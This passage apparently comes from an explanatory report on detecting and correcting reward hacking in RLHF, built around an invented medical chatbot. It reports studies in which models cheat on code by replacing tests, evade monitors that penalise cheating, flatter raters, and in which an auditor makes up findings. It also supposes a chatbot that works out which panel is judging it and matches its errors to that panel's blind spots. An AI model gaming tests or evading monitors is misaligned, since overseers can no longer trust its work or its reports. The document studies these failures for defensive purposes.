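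A more sensitive alarm isn't always better. If the company raised an alarm whenever the count was 1 or more, it would catch about 9 of the 10 harmful versions but also stop 26 of the 90 good ones. With a two-week second check after every alarm, the total number of dangerous answers per 100 versions would rise from about 32,000 to about 50,000. If harmful versions went unnoticed for 12 weeks, the two rules would lead to about the same number of dangerous answers.

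All these inputs are invented, and a real company would know some of them only roughly. It should still write down its estimates and its threshold before it sees the results. Otherwise, a team that has just watched users' approval rise will find it easy to dismiss the physicians' alarm as false.

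## Correcting the model and testing the correction

Suppose the medical company's tests show that training has made its chatbot leave out urgent warnings more often, and that lay raters accept most of these answers. The company can change the model, the evaluators or the way it turns their judgments into a reward. Some of these remedies can hide the fault without removing it, so it has to test whichever one it chooses.

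### Going back to an earlier checkpoint

The quickest remedy is to return to a checkpoint from before the fault spread, much as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. This takes little effort, but it leaves the reward unchanged, so further training will probably bring the fault back.

The earlier checkpoint may also contain part of the fault. In the second section's example, an error that earned one point too many grew from 10% of answers to 23% at β = 1 and 45% at β = 2. A company that notices the problem at 45% and goes back to the 23% checkpoint still has more than twice the original error rate. If it then repairs the reward so that flawed and sound answers earn the same, further training should leave that share roughly unchanged. To get back to 10%, flawed answers have to earn a point less than sound ones for as long as they previously earned a point more. Restarting from the model before reinforcement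 learning, with the repaired reward, may be simpler.

### Raters who know more

Adding a few physicians to the rating pool changes the average rating only slightly. Suppose lay raters accept 70% of answers that omit an urgent warning and physicians accept 10%. If physicians supply a tenth of the ratings, the pooled acceptance rate is still 64%, and a reward model trained on those ratings will learn roughly that average. The company would do better to train a second reward model on the physicians' error reports alone, and subtract points whenever that model predicts a dangerous error. The lay raters could then focus on clarity.

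Model-written critiques are a cheaper way to give raters knowledge they lack. In OpenAI's study of planted bugs, described earlier, the AI reviewer caught more bugs than the contractors did. Contractors who worked with it caught about as many bugs as it did alone and reported fewer that didn't exist. But a critique can also mislead a rater who would otherwise have judged correctly, and a critic built from the same model as the chatbot may share its gaps in medical knowledge.

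The company can measure both effects by repeating its planted-error audit with critiques. Suppose the critiques reduce the share of answers with missing warnings that the panel accepts from 70% to 40%, but increase the share of sound answers it rejects from 20% to 30%. If 5% of answers lack a needed warning and the rest are sound, then for every 1,000 answers, the panel accepts 15 fewer with missing warnings and rejects 95 more sound ones.

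A critic trained by reinforcement learning can itself overfit to its evaluator. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained Anthropic's small model Haiku 4.5 to investigate other models for hidden behaviours. They first tried two rewards that scored each investigation separately, and the auditor learned to make up alarming findings or state conclusions it had not established. They got better results when a judge compared two investigations of the same target, but they also had to include targets without hidden behaviours to keep the auditor from raising too many false alarms. These targets made up half the training in their best setup. A medical critic would likewise need to train on many sound answers.

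### Combining reward models and judges

In 2023, two studies tested whether several reward models are harder to exploit than one. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, by Coste and colleagues, used a gold reward model in place of people, as Gao and colleagues had. It combined several reward models by taking the lowest score or by subtracting points when the models disagreed. This nearly eliminated overoptimization in best-of-N sampling and reduced it in reinforcement learning. But because the gold model defined what counted as correct, the study could not test whether an ensemble would miss errors that human evaluators share.

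Eisenstein and colleagues found in *Helping or Herding?* that ensembles helped more when their members had separate pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a language model learns from text. Some exploits still worked because all the members made similar mistakes.

Suppose three reward models each give a sound answer 6 points, and give a flawed answer 9, 9 and 2. The flawed answer has the higher average score, but the sound answer has the higher minimum. If the third model makes the same mistake as the others and gives the flawed answer 8, the flawed answer ranks first by either measure.

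Averaging the ratings of LLM judges can also give a worse result than using one good judge alone. Liu and colleagues, whose comparison of five training judges appeared earlier, also trained a medical model on the average of ratings from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek-V3.1. It scored 0.307 on the medical benchmark, while a model trained on DeepSeek's ratings alone scored 0.338.

The researchers then used disagreement between the two judges to decide which answers the model should learn from. If the ratings differed by more than 30% of the scale, they replaced the answer's reward with the average reward of the undisputed answers to the same question. In GRPO this gives the answer an advantage of zero, so training neither reinforces nor discourages it. For example, if one judge rates an answer 9 and the other rates it 3, the average is 6. If the undisputed answers average 5, using 6 as the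 reward would reinforce the disputed answer, whereas this rule sets its reward to 5.

Ignoring about 5% of answers in this way raised the score from 0.307 to 0.347. A second pair of judges, DeepSeek and GPT-4o mini, scored highest, at 0.364. For this pair, the researchers also gave more weight to the judge whose rating was more certain, based on the probabilities it assigned to the possible scores. Certainty weighting without the disagreement rule scored 0.330, slightly below the best single judge's 0.339.

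GPT-4o mini also graded the benchmark, which may have inflated the second pair's scores, but it was not used to train the first pair. On a test of about 100 science questions with fixed answers, the best ensemble scored 0.412 and the best single judge 0.406, a difference that means little with so few questions.

For the medical company, this rule would stop training from reinforcing many answers that fool only one judge, but it would not help with answers that fool both. The rule also ignores a disputed answer without penalizing it, so if a physician has confirmed the error, the company should lower the answer's reward instead.

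### Lowering the reward for suspected exploitation

In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained two models against each other. A language model called the Hacker was trained to find answers that a fixed reward model overrated. A small classifier called the Auditor learned to recognise those answers from the reward model's internal activity, and the Hacker received a higher reward when the Auditor missed them.

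The Auditor's examples of good answers came from the original human preference data, which was first checked against measures of success for each task. Its examples of exploitation were Hacker answers that scored higher than the answer people had preferred but differed from the rejected answer in an unusual way inside the reward model.

The researchers then trained an ordinary policy with the reward

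adjusted reward = r × A^γ

where r is the reward model's score, A is the Auditor's estimate of the probability that the answer is genuine, and γ sets the severity. With γ = 2, an answer that the Auditor considers 90% likely to be genuine keeps 81% of its reward, and one at 20% keeps 4%. (The scores must not be negative, because shrinking a negative score would raise it.)

These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B:

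| Training method | Sycophancy | Helpfulness | Cheating on code | Code that passes hidden tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 34.1% | 44.8 | 3.8% | 31.6% |
| Ordinary RLHF | 67.6% | 79.2 | 56.9% | 37.1% |
| Average of several reward models | 49.8% | 66.9 | 40.6% | 36.5% |
| Reward model retrained on the Hacker's answers | 43.1% | 70.4 | 32.3% | 36.8% |
| **Auditor adjusts the reward** | **36.4%** | **78.6** | **18.4%** | **38.4%** |

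Averaging reward models reduced sycophancy but also removed much of the gain in helpfulness. The Auditor removed nearly all of the rise in sycophancy and kept almost all of the helpfulness gain. It worked less well on code, where the policy still cheated nearly five times as often as before reinforcement learning.

Auditors trained on sycophancy also detected excessive length well, and vice versa, but neither kind was much better than chance at detecting cheating on code. So the company can't assume that an Auditor trained on flattery will detect missing warnings.

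The method also depends on the original preferences. If raters preferred the gentle wrong answer about lung surgery, and no other check caught it, the Auditor would learn to classify such answers as genuine. Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that flaws in the preference data may need other remedies. The Auditor mainly reduces M, the first section's symbol for the reward model's own errors, and leaves the raters' errors in place.

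### How a correction can hide the fault

Any detector that affects the reward becomes another evaluator, so the policy can learn to exploit what the detector misses. For instance, when Williams and colleagues tried vetoes with simulated users, the vetoes stopped some obvious lies but left subtler manipulation in place.

In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on programming problems where it could cheat by replacing the tests, and ran each setup ten times. In some setups they penalised answers flagged by a monitor, which was either an LLM judge or a probe of the model's internal activity. Most of the runs with this penalty still ended in cheating, and the monitors became less accurate because the model's cheating had changed to evade them.

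The researchers compared these with artificial monitors, which they made by randomly flipping some of the true labels. Artificial monitors that were 70% or 90% accurate did as well as or better than real monitors of equal or higher accuracy. Their random errors had no pattern for the policy to learn. With the 90% monitor, cheating earned an average of 0.8 points, compared with about 1.25 for an honest attempt. A real monitor's errors follow a pattern, and a policy that learns it can cheat without being penalized.

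A detector's accuracy before training therefore poorly predicts how well it will work as part of the reward. Stronger or more frequent penalties suppressed more cheating, but the policy evaded them more often. A probe trained on cheating from earlier runs stopped the cheating in new runs, but the policy's internal activity still shifted in a way that lowered the probe's scores, which the answers alone would not have revealed.

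Adding easier problems to the training set also reduced cheating, which fits the earlier finding that policies exploited a judge only on hard problems. Wong and colleagues then applied their findings to writing biographies and to a medical chat task, in which the model could earn half marks by agreeing with a patient's wrong diagnosis. Some of the redesigned monitors reduced the unwanted behaviour to its level before training.

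The company should keep at least one detector out of the reward and use it only for measurement. If the detector in the reward shows a steep fall in missing warnings and the other shows almost no fall, the chatbot has probably learned to score well on the first.

### One bias in place of another

A correction can remove the bias it targets but strengthen a different one. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) shows this effect in an experiment and proves that a common way of testing corrections cannot detect it.

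The experiment used Llama 3.2 3B and a reward model, with a length penalty at three strengths, including zero, and four runs at each. At the highest strength, answers averaged 170 tokens, compared with 204 without the penalty. The model's stated confidence in its answers also rose from 80% to 84%, and its accuracy on trivia questions without answer choices fell from 56% to 41%. Neither measure changed in the runs without the penalty. Accuracy on the multiple-choice test MMLU did not change even at the highest strength, so a check using MMLU alone would have missed these effects.

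The researchers suggest that a length penalty discourages hedging, and that reward models treat the absence of hedging as confidence. The experiment shows that the penalty caused both changes. It doesn't show that overconfidence caused the drop in accuracy, since shorter answers may also have left the model less space to reason.

Their theorem concerns tests on a fixed set of answers, the usual way to check a reward model. They prove that the same correction to the same reward model can have four different outcomes, depending on which model the company then trains: a true fix, an improvement in which another bias also shifts, a new bias without any improvement, or an overcorrection that makes answers worse. Every score on the fixed set is the same in all four cases, even a score that uses the true quality of each answer.

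A simple version of the proof assumes that the features of answers follow normal distributions. Suppose the reward model gives g undeserved points for each unit of length, and the correction removes them. If β is again the strength of the optimization, the average of any other feature then changes by

−β × g × (covariance of that feature with length in the starting model's answers)

The covariance is positive if the feature tends to increase with length and negative if it tends to decrease. It depends on the answers that this particular model writes, so a fixed set of answers from elsewhere doesn't reveal it. If longer answers tend to be less confident, removing the reward for length makes the policy more confident. The same rule applies to accuracy, which gives the four outcomes:

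| In the starting model's answers | Longer answers are less accurate | Longer answers are more accurate |
|---|---|---|
| **Length and confidence are unrelated** | True fix | Overcorrection |
| **Length and confidence are related** | Improvement, but confidence shifts | Another bias replaces the first |

Lamparth and colleagues also retested a published method for removing length bias. With all prompts pooled, it cut the average correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037. Among answers to the same prompt, however, all four of the strongest reward models now penalised length, and for three of them this correlation was larger than the original one. The pooled figure was misleading because a policy earns reward by choosing among answers to the same prompt.

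None of the 30 published corrections the researchers surveyed came with enough evidence to rule out substitution. Twelve came with reports of better results from the trained policy, but without checks for a stated list of other biases.

They recommend testing the corrected reward by using it to select answers or train a model, then examining the resulting answers. The medical company would do best-of-N sampling or a short training run, once with the old reward and once with the corrected one. It would compare the two sets of answers for correctness, length, stated confidence and sycophancy, then repeat the comparison with a starting model from a different family. It should also check whether the correction changed the spread of the rewards, because doubling every reward has the same effect as doubling β.

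The researchers prove that this comparison distinguishes the four outcomes, provided the company can measure true quality and has listed the right biases. A bias that isn't on the list can still grow unnoticed.

### Could a varied panel make things worse?

The members of a more varied panel share fewer errors, but the variety might favour a policy that works out who is judging. Suppose the company uses ten panels with different blind spots. Each panel accepts 70% of the errors in its own blind spot and 10% of other errors. A chatbot that always makes the same kind of error has it accepted 16% of the time, on average across the panels. A chatbot that recognises the panel and chooses an error to match its blind spot still succeeds 70% of the time.

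*Physics of RL* presents a mathematical toy model that gives a general reason to take this seriously. The model suggests the hypothesis that more varied reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. In the model, reward-seeking can start out much rarer than competing motivations and still become dominant if the training is varied enough.

Testing such a hypothesis on real models requires measurements. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, presents a mathematical framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The researchers' tests of the framework on several training pipelines and models support their account of how traits spread.

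The danger of a varied panel is a further inference, because varying what raters know is different from varying the tasks. Evidence on reward-seeking is also mixed. OpenAI's o3 became more responsive to its grader during training (see the section on beliefs). *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), a course project, applied the same test to the open model Olmo 3 and did not find the effect. A null result on this test is hard to interpret, so one small project doesn't settle the matter.

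The risk also depends on whether the chatbot can tell who will judge its answers. If the company assigns questions to panels at random and never reveals which panel will judge, the chatbot can't tailor its answers to that panel, unlike one rated by the users it is talking to. The benefit of a varied panel seems more certain than the danger, so the company should widen its panel, hide the raters' identity, and then repeat the tests of the chatbot's beliefs about its raters.

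### The retest

The company should plan the retest before it chooses a correction. If its audit covers six types of error, it can pick four at random to use in the correction and hold out the other two. The engineers should not know which two. A good correction should generalise to the held-out types, just as exploitation generalised to held-out types in Sheshadri and colleagues' model.

The final panel should consist of people who took no part in training, the original audit or choosing the correction. Physicians who did not write the correction should supply the reference judgment, because those who wrote it may overlook what it missed. The corrected chatbot must answer new questions, and the faulty version should answer the same ones for comparison. Reusing the planted answers would show only whether the evaluators have improved.

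In this invented example, the figures are wrong answers that the lay panel accepted, per 1,000 answers:

| Type of error | Before the correction | After the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Missing urgent warning (used in the correction) | 35 | 4 |
| Wrong treatment (held out) | 4 | 5 |
| Overconfident diagnosis (held out) | 12 | 31 |
| **Total** | **51** | **40** |

The total has fallen, and the original fault has almost disappeared. But overconfident diagnoses have more than doubled, so the correction has partly replaced one bias with another. The company should write down a limit for each type, as well as for the total, before anyone sees the results.

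A sensible limit requires evidence that an error has not become much more common. A small test that finds no significant increase isn't enough, because it might have missed a large one. The company could require the 95% margin of error to exclude a rise of 10 accepted errors per 1,000 answers, or one percentage point. Suppose that, for a given type of error, only one of the two versions has an accepted error on 3% of the questions. The number of questions needed for an 80% chance of passing is then approximately

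n = 7.85 × 0.03 / (0.01 + d)²

where d is the true reduction in the error rate. If the correction left this type of error unchanged, d is zero and the company needs about 2,400 questions. If it reduced the rate by half a point, about 1,050 are enough.

The correction has to pass the test for all three types in the table. If it left each type unchanged and the results were independent, it would have only about a 50% chance of passing all three tests with 2,400 questions. About 3,500 questions would raise that chance to 80%.

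If the chatbot fails, the engineers will investigate why and use what they learn from the two held-out types in the next correction. The next retest therefore needs new held-out types, raters and questions. Repeated attempts also give bad corrections more chances to pass by luck. A correction that raises one type of error by exactly a point has a 2.5% chance of passing that type's test. Over ten independent attempts with equally bad corrections, the chance that at least one passes is 22%, so the company should also limit the number of attempts in advance.
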